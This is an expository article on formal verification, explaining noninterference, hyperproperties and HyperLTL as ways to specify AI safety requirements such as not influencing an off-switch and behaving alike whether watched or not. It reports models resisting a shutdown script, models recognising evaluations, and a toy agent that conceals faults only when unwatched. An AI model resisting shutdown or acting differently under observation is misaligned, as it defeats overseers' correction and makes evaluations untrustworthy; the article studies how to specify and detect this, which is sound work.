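# Hyperproperties and noninterference as specifications for counterfactual requirements on AI agents

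## Requirements that compare several runs

In formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves facts about programs, a specification is a precise statement of what a system must do. Most specifications apply to one execution at a time, such as a rule that a program never divides by zero or that a server answers every request. Whether an execution satisfies such a rule depends only on that execution. Some requirements on AI agents (systems that choose and carry out actions in pursuit of a goal) instead relate what happens in one execution to what happens in another where something was different. Two examples from AI safety are that an agent does not influence whether people press its off-switch, and that it behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching. Researchers in computer security have studied requirements of this form since 1982 under the name noninterference, and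 a general theory now covers them under the name hyperproperties.

The off-switch requirement goes back to Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. In their model, an agent takes one action, its programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent takes a final action. They wanted a utility function (the quantity that the agent maximises) that makes the agent shut down after a press and gives it no incentive to prevent or cause the press. Obedience is easy to judge from one execution, which shows whether a shutdown follows a press. Prevention is harder to judge because a prevented press never happens. Soares and colleagues therefore compare the probability of a press under two actions, only one of which appears in any execution. Their example of a manipulative action is one that has some drawback for the agent and makes a press less likely than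 it would be under some "default" action.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) keeps the ban on preventing shutdown requests but drops the ban on causing them, since he does not assume that an agent headed for catastrophe does wrong by encouraging people to stop it. The remaining ban still requires a comparison between runs. He also describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it answered further problems anyway, and the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) did so between 88% and 95% of the time. This criterion applies to each run separately, so it would not have detected a model that had talked its operators out of installing the script.

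Developers often imply the comparison in their own wording. For example, Anthropic wants its Claude models to avoid "undermining appropriate human mechanisms to oversee AI", and undermining oversight means leaving it weaker than it would otherwise have been.

The observation requirement has a precedent outside AI. In the diesel emissions scandal, carmakers sold cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and reduced emissions while it ran. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) traces this to the use of a single, precisely defined test setup, in which the European Union had only one official speed profile for the car to follow. The clean laboratory readings were accurate, and the fault lay in how they differed from readings on the road. Checking for such software therefore means comparing two or more executions of the same system, according to *Conformance Relations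 and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (2020). *Is your software on dope?* (2017) gives the everyday example of a printer that ought to produce the same printout, with the same alerts, with any compatible cartridge.

Language models can be built to do the same sort of thing. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to write type hints (notes in Python code on what kind of value a variable holds) during evaluation and to leave them out in deployment. Models without this training can also tell tests from use to some extent. The same paper reports a UK AI Security Institute finding that, when asked after an interaction whether it was an evaluation, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 12.5% of evaluation contexts and Opus 4.6 detected 45.5%. The rate at which the model raised the matter unprompted fell from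 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. Recognising a test does not mean that a model will misbehave outside it, but an agent needs some cue that distinguishes tests from use before it can treat them differently.

### Runs, systems and trace properties

A run, or trace, is one complete execution of a system, recorded as a sequence of steps. Each step is the set of statements true at that moment, drawn from a fixed finite list of basic statements such as "the button is down". In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) model a system as a non-empty set of infinite runs. If an execution stops, they repeat its last state forever so that they don't have to treat finite and infinite runs separately.

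Most systems have too many runs to list, so verification tools work from a finite transition system, also called a Kripke structure. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2023) defines it by a set of states, one initial state, a function that gives the possible next states for each state, and a label on each state listing the facts true there. Every state must have at least one successor. A run is the sequence of labels produced by starting at the initial state and following transitions indefinitely. The system is the set of all such runs, and a structure with only a few states can have infinitely many of them.

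A trace property is a requirement that can be judged on each run alone. It is defined as the set P of acceptable runs, and a system with the set of runs T meets it exactly when every run in T is also in P (T ⊆ P). Clarkson and Schneider's examples include the policy that a system never writes to the network after reading from a file and the requirement that every request for service eventually gets a response.

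Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the usual language for writing trace properties down. It adds four operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if":

- X φ, "next": φ holds at the next step.
- G φ, "always": φ holds now and at every later step.
- F φ, "eventually": φ holds now or at some later step.
- φ U ψ, "until": ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.

"Next" and "until" are enough to define the other temporal operators. F φ ("eventually φ") is "true until φ", and G φ ("always φ") is "not eventually not φ". The rule that a pressed button leads to shutdown becomes G(press → F off), which means that at every step, if the button is pressed, the agent is off at that step or later. *A temporal logic of security* (Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski, 2013) expresses guaranteed service with a formula of the same shape, G(req → F resp).

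A Kripke structure satisfies an LTL formula when all its runs do. The formula is evaluated on each run separately, so it cannot refer to the others. This is enough for many purposes, but Clarkson and Schneider describe ordinary requirements that cannot be checked one run at a time. A one-second limit on the mean response time within each execution is a trace property, but the same limit on the mean over all executions is not, because whether a slow execution is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

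### Three agents and a fault

A very small example shows the same thing for AI agents. A machine may have a fault, and an agent can report the fault or conceal it. Four facts, each 0 or 1, describe what happens:

- f: there is a fault.
- w: someone is watching the agent.
- a: the agent's action, 0 for report and 1 for conceal.
- p: someone presses the off-switch.

The world sets f and w freely, and the agent chooses a after seeing both. People press the switch exactly when there is a fault and the agent reports it, so p = 1 exactly when f = 1 and a = 0. All four values are set in the first step and never change, so four digits in the order f, w, a, p describe a whole run. Each agent below is a Kripke structure with a blank initial state that leads to four other states, each of whose only transition is back to itself.

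The reporter always plays a = 0, the concealer always plays a = 1, and the switcher plays a = 1 only when there is a fault and nobody is watching.

| Situation | Reporter | Concealer | Switcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault, unwatched | 0000 | 0010 | 0000 |
| No fault, watched | 0100 | 0110 | 0100 |
| Fault, unwatched | 1001 | 1010 | 1010 |
| Fault, watched | 1101 | 1110 | 1101 |

The observation requirement for this world is that any two runs of the agent with equal f have equal a. The agent may respond to the fault but not to the watcher, since two runs that differ only in w must have the same action. The reporter passes because its action is always 0, and the concealer passes because its action is always 1. The switcher fails on the pair 1010 and 1101 because both runs have a fault but their actions differ.

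Neither run in that pair is suspicious on its own. The concealer, which passes, can also produce 1010. The reporter, which also passes, can produce 1101 and the switcher's other two runs, 0000 and 0100.

This nearly proves that no trace property expresses the requirement. Suppose some trace property P did, so that an agent meets the requirement exactly when all its runs lie in P. The reporter and the concealer both meet the requirement, so all their runs lie in P. Every run of the switcher is a run of one or the other, so all its runs lie in P too, and it should meet the requirement. But it doesn't, so there is no such P.

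Together, the reporter and the concealer produce all eight runs possible in this world, so a trace property that accepts both agents must accept every run. Four situations and two actions allow sixteen deterministic agents. The property therefore accepts all sixteen, even though only four of them ignore the watcher.

A stricter trace property, such as G ¬a ("never conceal"), would be a different requirement from the original. The switcher breaks it in the run 1010, but so does the concealer. Such a property is a good requirement where somebody can state the right action in advance. For an agent that writes software or gives advice, usually nobody has a list of the right outputs, but we can still require the same output in two situations.

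Another option is to extend each run's record to include what the agent would have done with the watcher's presence reversed. Whether the two entries match is then a property of a single run, but filling in the second entry requires running the agent twice. Verification tools use this technique, called self-composition. It still compares two executions, but builds the comparison into the system being checked.

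### The off-switch in the same world

The run 1010 also shows why a single run cannot establish whether an agent influenced its off-switch. There was a fault, nobody was watching, the agent concealed the fault, and nobody pressed the switch. Had the agent reported the fault, someone would have pressed the switch, giving the run 1001, so the concealment prevented the press.

In a slightly different world, a press also requires somebody to be watching. The run 1010 can occur there too, but a report would have led to 1000, again without a press, so concealment made no difference. The same record is therefore compatible with concealment having an influence in the first world and none in the second.

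The switcher itself produces both of the runs that show it violating the observation requirement, 1010 and 1101. But the run 1001, which shows that concealing the fault prevented a press, comes from neither the switcher nor the concealer, because neither ever reports an unwatched fault. The specification therefore has to name another behaviour that produces this run. In Soares and colleagues' model, the "default" action fills this role.

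### Sameness of behaviour is not goodness of behaviour

The concealer passes the observation requirement while hiding every fault, and nobody ever presses its off-switch. If faults are dangerous, it is the worst of the three agents. It is worse even than the switcher, which reports faults when it is watched.

The requirement does give evaluators a reason to trust tests. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, observes that safety evaluation assumes an agent follows the same or a sufficiently similar policy under evaluation and in deployment. Without that assumption, the same evaluation record can fit several policies that differ sharply elsewhere, and no finite amount of such evidence will distinguish them. For example, an evaluator who sees only watched runs gets 0100 and 1101 from both the reporter and the switcher, and further watched tests only repeat those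 two runs.

Suppose instead that the evaluator knows the agent meets the observation requirement, and sees it report a fault in a watched run. Any unwatched run with a fault has the same f, so it must have the same a, and the agent reports the fault there too. The requirement therefore extends the trace property "faults get reported" from the watched runs to all the others. By the same reasoning, a single watched run with a fault is enough to show that the concealer hides faults in every run. An evaluator therefore needs both a test of whether the behaviour is right and a guarantee that the behaviour does not depend on the test. For real language models, the guarantee is much harder to get.

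A difference between runs need not indicate bad behaviour either. An agent that concealed faults only when watched would fail the observation requirement, as the switcher does, though it would report every fault when unwatched. In an off-switch example from Soares and colleagues, an agent takes extra trouble to ensure that a new subagent accepts correction. The programmers notice, feel reassured and become less likely to press the button. The agent has manipulated nobody, although it has lowered the chance of a press at some loss to itself, as their manipulative action does.

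## Noninterference in computer security

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced noninterference for computers that hold secrets and serve several users. Noninterference holds when nothing one group of users does with certain commands affects what another group sees.

Most earlier work had stated security as rules about access. The best-known set of rules, the Bell–LaPadula model, assigns every program and file a level and lets a program read only at or below its own level and write only at or above it. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, objects that such rules describe a mechanism, so they give no guidance where the mechanism falls short. A system can also follow the rules and still be obviously insecure, for instance if its designer swaps the meanings of "observe" and "alter". Some programs are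 exempt from these rules. A file server, for example, has to handle files at every level, so the model treats it as a "trusted process". Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996), in *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, point out that the model has no standard rules for how such a process should behave.

### The 1982 definition

Goguen and Meseguer model the computer as a machine with sets of users, commands and states, including an initial state. One function gives the next state when a given user issues a given command in a given state. Another gives the output that each user sees in each state. The machine is therefore deterministic, so the same commands in the same order always produce the same outputs.

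Now pick a group of users who must not have an effect (the high users) and one user who must stay unaffected (the low user). Let w be any finite sequence of commands, each marked with the user who issued it. Deleting every high user's command from w and keeping the rest in order gives the sequence purge(w). If see(w) stands for what the low user sees after w, the high users do not interfere with the low user exactly when

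see(w) = see(purge(w)) for every sequence w.

The definition compares a run with a second run in which the high users did nothing. It covers every w, so the guarantee holds however the high users behave. This matters because of Trojan horses, programs that look useful but secretly pass a user's data to somebody else. Inspection may not reveal whether a program is a Trojan horse, as Brackin and colleagues note, so designers try to build systems that stay secure even when running malicious programs.

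A machine with four states is enough to illustrate the definition. Its state is two bits, h and l, which both start at 0. The high user has one command, "toggle", which flips h. The low user has one command, "flip", which flips l, and always sees the value of l. Purging a sequence removes every "toggle" and keeps every "flip", so the original and purged sequences end with the same l, and the high user does not interfere with the low user.

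If the low user has a second command, "copy", which sets l to the value of h, then the high user interferes. After "toggle, copy" the low user sees 1, but the purge removes the toggle, and after "copy" alone the low user sees 0. The toggle doesn't change the low user's output until the copy, one command later. The definition covers this delayed effect because w can be any sequence, however long.

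### Proof by unwinding

Nobody can check infinitely many sequences one by one. Goguen and Meseguer's second paper on the subject therefore reduced the problem to conditions on single commands, a method called unwinding. In Rushby's version, the person doing the proof chooses for each user u a relation "s and t look alike to u" between states. It has to be an equivalence relation, so that two states that both look like a third also look like each other. Three conditions must hold:

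- Output consistency: if two states look alike to u, then u sees the same output in both.
- Step consistency: if two states look alike to u, then any command leads from them to two states that also look alike to u.
- Local respect: if a user who must not interfere with u issues a command, the state after it looks to u like the state before it.

These conditions are enough because they keep the states of the actual run and the purged run looking alike to u. Both runs start in the same state. When the next command comes from a user who may influence u, both runs carry it out, and step consistency keeps their states alike to u. When it comes from a high user, only the actual run carries it out. By local respect, its new state looks to u like its old one, and so still looks like the purged run's state. At the end, output consistency gives u the same output in both runs. Rushby's proof is this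 argument written as an induction on the length of the command sequence.

For the machine without "copy", we can define two states as looking alike to the low user when they have the same l. All three conditions then hold, because the output is l, toggle doesn't change l, and flip does the same thing to l whatever h is. With "copy", no relation satisfies all three conditions. Local respect requires the states h=0, l=0 and h=1, l=0 to look alike, because a toggle leads from the first to the second. Step consistency for "copy" then requires h=0, l=0 and h=1, l=1 to look alike, but the low user sees 0 in one and 1 in the other.

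Rushby proves that a suitable relation exists for every machine that is secure under the purge definition. In this relation, two reachable states look alike to u when no further sequence of commands would let u tell them apart. *The Generic Unwinding Theorem for CSP Noninterference Security* (Noce, 2015) extends the method beyond state machines to CSP, a mathematical language for describing processes that communicate.

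### Secrecy and integrity

The obvious use of the definition is to specify secrecy. The high users have secrets that the low user has no right to know. If nothing the high users do changes what the low user sees, the low user learns nothing about what they did.

Goguen and Meseguer's first example works equally well for integrity, the protection of something from tampering. It requires that commands to create, write, modify or delete a file F not interfere with user u. Then no such command can change what u reads from F, and if F did not exist at the start, u will always be told that it does not exist. The formula is the same as for secrecy, but the high party is now someone we don't trust and the low side is something we want to protect.

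The observation requirement on AI agents fits the secrecy reading. The machine is the agent, the watchers are the high users, and the agent's behaviour is the low output. Under the requirement, someone who sees only that behaviour cannot tell whether anyone is watching. A stronger version would also hide from the agent whether anyone is watching. If a deterministic agent's inputs do not depend on the watchers, its behaviour cannot depend on them either, but such inputs are hard to arrange for language models that can already recognise some of their tests.

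The off-switch requirement fits the integrity reading of noninterference. The agent is a high user, the world around it is the machine, and the state of the switch is the low output. If the world satisfies noninterference, the switch is safe from any agent, just as a secure computer is safe from any Trojan horse. People can rely on this protection without understanding the agent.

Few useful worlds would satisfy noninterference, though. In the fault example, people press the switch when there is a fault and the agent reports it. If the agent's only command is "report", the purge deletes the report, so people don't press the switch. An agent that reports the fault therefore interferes with its switch, while one that conceals the fault doesn't, because it issues no command. This is partly because the purge uses an agent that does nothing as the baseline, and other baselines are possible. It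 is also because noninterference bans all influence, including the influence that people want a truthful report to have.

Another gap in the 1982 definition is that it covers what high users do, but not secrets that are in the machine from the start. A machine that begins with a password on the low user's screen satisfies the definition, because no high command put it there. Von Oheimb's *Information Flow Control Revisited* therefore adds a companion notion called nonleakage and calls the combination noninfluence. The gap affects the observation requirement because the watcher's presence in the fault example is also a fact about the situation, not a command, so the purge has nothing to delete.

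### Observational determinism

Observational determinism, which Finkbeiner credits to Zdancewic and Myers (2003), requires that any two runs with the same low input look the same to a low observer. It does not use the purge, and the high inputs may differ in any way, whether they are commands or facts about the starting situation.

The observation requirement in the fault example has this form, with the fault f as the low input, the watcher w as the high input and the action a as the output.

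The definition also applies to nondeterministic systems, where the same inputs can lead to different runs. A program that ignores its secret and prints the result of a coin toss fails it, because two runs with the same low input can print different results. A language model that picks its words at random would fail for the same reason, even if being watched did not affect how it picked them. Other definitions for nondeterministic systems, such as generalized noninterference, require only that a suitable matching run exists.

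Observational determinism is strict, but its guarantee survives later changes that only remove possible runs. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that prints 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing freely among the three. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a policy that requires only this. A programmer may then make it always print the secret bit. This change only removes possible runs, but the new program reveals the secret. The original system already violates observational determinism, because one of its runs prints 0 and another prints 1. If a system satisfies observational determinism, every pair of its runs meets the requirement, so removing runs cannot create a pair that violates it.

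How "look the same" is defined also matters. Clarkson and Schneider note that Zdancewic and Myers compare two runs only up to the end of the shorter one, so a system can still leak information by stopping. An agent that behaved the same whether or not it was watched, except that it stopped work early when unwatched, would satisfy this definition.

### Declassification

Many systems have to reveal something about their secrets. A login screen, for example, shows a stranger whether a guess matches the password, so its output depends on the password. Declassification is the deliberate release of part of a secret. A requirement can allow for it by making two runs look the same only if they agree on both the low inputs and the released fact, which here is whether the guess was right. Runs with the passwords "rose" and "lily" must still look the same if the guess is "iris", which is wrong in both,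 but they may differ if the guess is "rose", which is right in only one.

Designers need to choose carefully which facts a system may release, because small releases add up. For example, someone who tries every four-digit PIN will find the right one using only permitted answers.

An AI agent that truthfully answers the question "is this conversation being logged?" has to give different answers depending on whether it is, so it breaks the plain observation requirement. Its developers could exempt that answer and still require the rest of its behaviour to stay the same.

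### Influence through a named channel

Declassification in this form limits what information gets through, while another relaxation of noninterference limits the route it takes. Rushby's main example is a device that encrypts messages before they are sent over a network. Plaintext messages arrive on the Red side. The body of each message goes through an encryption unit (Crypto), while the header, which the network has to read, goes around it through a Bypass. The Black side recombines the header and the encrypted body and sends them out. Red should be able to influence Black only through Crypto or the Bypass. The permitted influence is intransitive, meaning that Red may influence Crypto and Crypto may influence Black, but Red may not influence Black directly.

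The ordinary purge cannot express this. If Red must not interfere with Black, the output visible to Black must stay the same when the purge deletes all of Red's actions. That condition fails here because Red is the source of all the data that Black sends out.

Haigh and Young repaired the definition with a purge that deletes fewer actions. It keeps an action if later actions form a chain of policy-permitted links through which its influence may reach the observer. Suppose Red acts, then Crypto acts, then Red acts again. For Black, the old purge would delete both of Red's actions. The new purge keeps the first, because Crypto acted after it, and deletes only the second.

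Rushby changes only one of the unwinding conditions, replacing step consistency with a weaker condition. If two states look alike both to u and to the user who issues a command, they must still look alike to u after the command. His example is a machine with three registers, all initially 0. User U can set the first to 1, V can set the second to 2, W can write the sum of these two into the third, and X can read the third. U and V may influence W, and W may influence X. If X's view is just its own register, ordinary step consistency fails, because the value W writes there depends on two registers that X cannot see. The weaker condition holds because W can see them. In an insecure variant, X reads the sum of the first two registers directly. If U acts and X then reads, X gets 1. But W never acted, so the purge deletes U's action, and X should have got 0.

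Intransitive policies have been difficult to define correctly. Rushby reports that Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt was wrong, and he argues that Haigh and Young's unwinding theorem is also wrong. He checked the proof of his own version by computer. But van der Meyden (2012), in *Architectural Refinement and Notions of Intransitive Noninterference*, objects to the definition that Rushby shares with Haigh and Young. Suppose two users each report to a different supervisor, and both supervisors may influence an observer. If both users act and then both supervisors act, the purge keeps all four actions in their original order. The definition therefore lets the observer learn which user acted first, although neither supervisor knew. Rushby's unwinding conditions rule this out, so they are stricter than the definition they were meant to prove that a system meets. Van der Meyden proposes a definition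 that matches them.

The off-switch requirement seems to call for a policy of this kind, since people want an agent's reports, but not its tampering, to affect the switch. A policy that lets the agent influence its overseers and the overseers influence the switch is too lenient. If the agent cuts the switch's wire and an overseer then presses the switch, the purge keeps the cut because an overseer's action follows it, so the tampering does not count as a violation.

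A separate reporting line solves this. The policy allows the agent to influence only the line, the line only the overseers, and the overseers only the switch. If the agent cuts the wire and an overseer then presses the switch, the purge deletes the cut because the line has not acted in between. The purged run ends in a shutdown and the actual run does not, so a world in which the agent can cut the wire fails the requirement. Messages that the line has passed on survive the purge, including reports that may lead to a press, lies, and reassurances that talk the overseers out of pressing. Rushby says that what Crypto and the Bypass must do in his encryption device is a separate problem, and so is what an agent may send down the line.

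### Secure components, insecure system

Secure components do not always make a secure system, a problem McCullough (1987) took up in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property*. Brackin and colleagues, including McCullough, give an example with two small systems.

System A receives and sends high messages, in any number and at any time. At some point it sends the low message "stop". It then sends "odd" or "even", depending on how many high messages it received and sent before the stop. System B works the same way, except it receives the "stop" from outside.

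Both systems are nondeterministic, so the 1982 definition does not apply to them. The example uses a more general property called deducibility security, which requires whatever the low user sees to be compatible with every possible sequence of high inputs. Each system has this property on its own. For example, if A announces "even", it may have received three high messages and sent one, or received and sent none.

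A and B can be connected so that each sends its high messages to the other and A's "stop" goes to B. Every message between them adds one to both counts, so if no high message arrives from outside, the counts are equal and the announcements agree. But if A and B exchange two messages and A receives one more from outside, A counts three and announces "odd", while B counts two and announces "even". A low user who sees the two announcements differ knows that a high message came in from outside, which neither announcement would have revealed alone. Similarly, if two AI agents send each other messages, their combined behaviour could reveal whether anyone is watching, even if neither agent's behaviour does so alone.

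The leak in the example is small, but Brackin and colleagues warn that several slightly leaky systems can combine into a very leaky one. They trace the problem to what B does when a high message arrives immediately before the "stop". B then has no time to send a message to restore the count, so the two inputs together have a different effect from the "stop" alone.

Their remedy is a stronger property called restrictiveness, which resembles the unwinding conditions. A restrictive system accepts any input at any time. If two states look alike to the low user, equivalent inputs must produce equivalent outputs and lead to states that still look alike to that user. Brackin and colleagues prove that connecting restrictive systems always produces a restrictive system. They remark, without proof, that restrictiveness coincides with noninterference on the deterministic machines that Goguen and Meseguer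 considered. Weaker properties can be enough when the connections are simpler. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that composition without feedback preserves noninterference, and they gave a method of composition that preserves it with feedback. Systems A and B have feedback because each sends messages to the other.

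## Hyperproperties and the logic HyperLTL

Noninterference, observational determinism and the observation requirement on AI agents all apply to a system's set of runs as a whole. In 2008 Clarkson and Schneider defined such requirements as hyperproperties. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, whereas a trace property is a set of acceptable runs. Since a system is a set of runs, a hyperproperty H is a set of sets of runs, and a system with the set of runs T satisfies H exactly when T ∈ H.

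The fault example is small enough that we can count the systems that meet the observation requirement. Its eight possible runs form 255 non-empty sets, each of which is a possible system. A system meets the requirement if any two of its runs with equal f have equal a. For each value of f there are four possible runs, two with a = 0 and two with a = 1, and an acceptable system cannot contain runs with both actions. This leaves seven options for each f: no runs (one option), one or both of the runs with a = 0 (three options), or one or both of the runs with a = 1 (three options). The two values of f therefore give 7 × 7 = 49 combinations, or 48 acceptable systems after excluding the empty set. These include the reporter and the concealer but not the switcher.

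Every trace property has a matching hyperproperty, which Clarkson and Schneider call its lift. The lift contains every system whose runs all satisfy the trace property. For example, four of the eight runs satisfy "never conceal", so its lift contains the 15 non-empty subsets of those four runs. No trace property expresses the observation requirement, so it is not the lift of any trace property.

A further level of sets would add nothing, because each system either meets a requirement or does not, however complicated the requirement is, and the systems that meet it form a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider extend this to requirements on several systems at once, such as that a group of programs do the same job in different ways. They combine the systems into one and state the requirement on the combined system.

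### Hypersafety and k-safety

This definition is too broad to help with checking, so Clarkson and Schneider extend an older classification of trace properties to hyperproperties. A safety property rules out some "bad thing", such as a write to the network after a file has been read. The bad thing must occur within a finite part of the run, and nothing that happens later can undo it. Formally, P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite initial piece m such that no run beginning with m is in P.

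For a hyperproperty, the bad thing is a finite set M of finite pieces of runs. Write M ≤ T when every piece in M is the beginning of some run in T. Then H is hypersafety if

every T ∉ H has a finite M ≤ T such that T' ∉ H for every T' with M ≤ T'.

If k pieces are always enough for M, then H is k-safety.

The observation requirement in the fault example is 2-safety. The switcher's bad thing consists of the beginnings of the runs 1010 and 1101, up to the step where the four values appear. Any system that has runs with these two beginnings violates the requirement, whatever other runs it has. The beginning of a single run would not be enough, because the 1-safety hyperproperties are exactly the lifts of safety properties.

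Some requirements can be checked only by comparing more than two runs. Suppose a system splits a secret into k shares, and anyone who collects all k can reconstruct it. The requirement that the system never output all k shares across its runs is k-safety, because a violation may take k runs, each revealing a different share. Clarkson and Schneider also consider the requirement that this hold for every k at once. That requirement is still hypersafety, because each violation involves finitely many shares, but it is not k-safety for any fixed k.

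If a requirement is a k-safety property, an evaluator can prove a violation with k finite logs, and a verification tool can use self-composition with k copies of the system to turn the requirement into an ordinary safety property.

### Hyperliveness

A liveness property requires a "good thing" that always remains possible, so any finite piece of a run can continue into a run that has the property. For example, a late response still answers a request. Similarly, a hyperproperty H is hyperliveness if any finite set of finite pieces can be extended to a system in H, where the extension may continue the pieces and add new runs.

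The limit on mean response time over all runs is hyperliveness, because however slow the runs seen so far, enough additional quick responses bring the mean back under the limit. Generalized noninterference is also hyperliveness, because it only requires that certain matching runs exist, and an extension can supply any that are missing.

Clarkson and Schneider imagine an observer who watches a system from outside and can restart it at any time. At any moment she has seen only a finite set of unfinished runs, from which she can learn some of what the system can do, but never that it cannot do something. She can therefore detect a violation of a hypersafety requirement if she happens to see the right runs, but she can never establish a violation of a hyperliveness requirement this way, because runs she has not seen might make the system satisfy it.

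Many requirements combine the two kinds. An agent's developers might require that it act the same whether or not anyone is watching and that every fault eventually get a report. Clarkson and Schneider prove that every hyperproperty has this form, as the intersection of a hypersafety and a hyperliveness requirement. The same theorem was already known for trace properties, and the argument is short:

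1. Given any H, let S contain each system T for which every finite M ≤ T extends to some system in H. S includes all of H. It is also hypersafety, because a system outside S has some M that does not extend to H, and every other system with those pieces is outside S for the same reason.
2. Let L contain every system that is in H or outside S. Take any finite set of pieces. If it extends to a system in H, that system is in L. If it doesn't, then every system that extends it is outside S, and so in L. Either way the pieces extend to a system in L, which makes L hyperliveness.
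3. A system in both S and L cannot be outside S, so it must be in H. The intersection is therefore exactly H.

### Removing runs

Programmers often begin with a design that leaves choices open, then settle them one by one. Each decision removes some of the system's possible runs, a process called refinement. Refinement always preserves trace properties, because if all of a system's runs are acceptable, so are the ones that remain. It preserves a hyperproperty exactly when every non-empty subset of an acceptable system's runs is also an acceptable system.

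Refinement preserves observational determinism and every other hypersafety requirement. If the remaining runs together contain a bad thing, the original system contained it too and already violated the requirement. Refinement also preserves some requirements outside hypersafety, such as the lift of "every request eventually gets a response".

Requirements that call for a matching run may no longer hold after refinement. In the fault example, an agent that tosses a coin to choose its action can produce all eight runs. It meets a weak form of the observation requirement, in which every run needs a counterpart with the same fault and the same action but the other value of w. Suppose a developer replaces the coin with a fixed rule, and the result happens to be the switcher. This is a refinement, because all four of the switcher's runs were already possible. But the run 1010 no longer has its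 counterpart 1110, so the agent no longer meets the weak requirement.

Removing runs from a set that meets the observation requirement cannot create a violation, but adding runs can. For example, the switcher's two watched runs meet the requirement by themselves, but the set violates it once the unwatched runs are added.

### HyperLTL

*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduced HyperLTL, which adds names for runs to LTL so that it can express hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider had not provided a logic for this. An older logic, CTL*, already had the quantifiers "for all paths" and "for some path", but each new quantifier replaces the path under discussion, so once a formula moves to a second path it can no longer refer to the first. HyperLTL gives each run a variable, such as π or π', and attaches that variable to every fact about the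 run. For example, press_π is true when someone presses the button in run π.

A HyperLTL formula has a row of quantifiers at the front and a body without quantifiers. With q for any basic fact, the grammar is

ψ ::= ∃π. ψ | ∀π. ψ | φ

φ ::= q_π | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | φ U φ

The symbol ∀π means "for every run π of the system", and ∃π means "there is a run π of the system". The other connectives, including "and" (∧), "if" (→) and "exactly when" (↔), have their usual definitions, as do G and F.

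To evaluate a formula on a system with the set of runs T, we need an assignment Π, which records the run that each variable currently stands for, and a step i. The expression Π, i ⊨ φ means that φ holds at step i under that assignment:

- Π, i ⊨ q_π if q is true at step i of the run Π(π).
- ¬, ∨, X and U work as they do in LTL, so that, for example, Π, i ⊨ X φ if Π, i+1 ⊨ φ.
- Π, i ⊨ ∃π. φ if some run t in T makes φ true at step i once π stands for t.
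- Π, i ⊨ ∀π. φ if every run t in T does so.

The system satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0 with no variables assigned. All the runs share the same step i, so X moves them all forward one step.

An LTL requirement needs only one quantifier. The rule that a press leads to shutdown becomes ∀π. G(press_π → F off_π). Observational determinism needs two. With a low input l that the system reads at the start and a low output o, it becomes

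∀π∀π'. (l_π ↔ l_π') → G(o_π ↔ o_π').

Declassification adds agreement on the released fact to the condition on the left. In Clarkson and colleagues' example, a system reads a password in its initial state and reveals in the next state whether it is correct. If c means "the password is correct", the formula is

∀π∀π'. ((l_π ↔ l_π') ∧ X(c_π ↔ c_π')) → G(o_π ↔ o_π').

HyperLTL can also express a limit on how much information a program leaks. For a deterministic program whose secret is equally likely to take any of its possible values, Clarkson and colleagues express a limit of n bits by ruling out any set of 2ⁿ + 1 runs that have the same low inputs but all differ in their low outputs. The formula must quantify over three runs for a limit of one bit and 1,025 runs for a limit of ten bits.

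### The observation requirement as a formula

A natural translation of the observation requirement is

∀π∀π'. G(f_π ↔ f_π') → G(a_π ↔ a_π').

If two runs always agree on the fault, they must always agree on the action, whatever the values of w.

Each of the three agents has four runs, two without a fault and two with one. All four runs begin with the same blank step. If two runs have different faults, the left side of the formula is false, so the formula is true for that pair. A run also always agrees with itself. This leaves two pairs to compare for each agent.

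| Agent | Actions without a fault (unwatched, watched) | Actions with a fault (unwatched, watched) | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | true |
| Concealer | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | true |
| Switcher | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | false |

The results match those of the original requirement. But everything in this example happens at once, and the formula has a flaw that appears only when events happen over time.

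### A difference at step 10

Suppose that faults can appear and disappear and that the agent chooses an action at every step. Take one watched run and one unwatched run with the same faults at steps 1 to 9. The agent reports these faults in the watched run and conceals them in the unwatched run. At step 10, a fault occurs in only one of the two runs. Because the faults differ at this step, G(f_π ↔ f_π') is false, and the formula is true for this pair even though the agent behaved differently in the nine steps before.

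Sometimes another pair of runs violates the formula anyway. If any beginning of a run can continue with any later faults, there is also an unwatched run with the same first nine steps whose later faults match those of the watched run, and these two runs violate the formula. In many realistic settings no such unwatched run exists. The people watching might always plant a test fault at step 10, so that no watched run has the same faults throughout as an unwatched one. The agent's own actions can also make the faults differ. If reported faults get repaired and concealed ones lead to further faults, then whenever the agent acts differently in two runs, later faults will differ too. The formula then doesn't constrain that pair, so even an agent like the switcher satisfies it.

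The flaw also changes how the requirement is classified. When faults can vary over time, the requirement is hyperliveness, so no finite record of the agent's behaviour can refute it. Given any finite set of finite prefixes of runs, we can extend each prefix with a different pattern of later faults. No two of the resulting runs agree on the faults forever, so the formula holds. In the original example, the requirement was 2-safety only because the faults there never change once they appear. The classification of Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference also depends on the class of systems, since Clarkson and Schneider show that it is hypersafety among deterministic state machines but not among systems in general.

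The repair is to compare actions only up to the point where the faults first differ. Finkbeiner gives a formula of this kind, called independence, for systems of several processes in which each process may use only its own inputs. For the agent it becomes

∀π∀π'. ¬(f_π ↔ f_π') R (a_π ↔ a_π').

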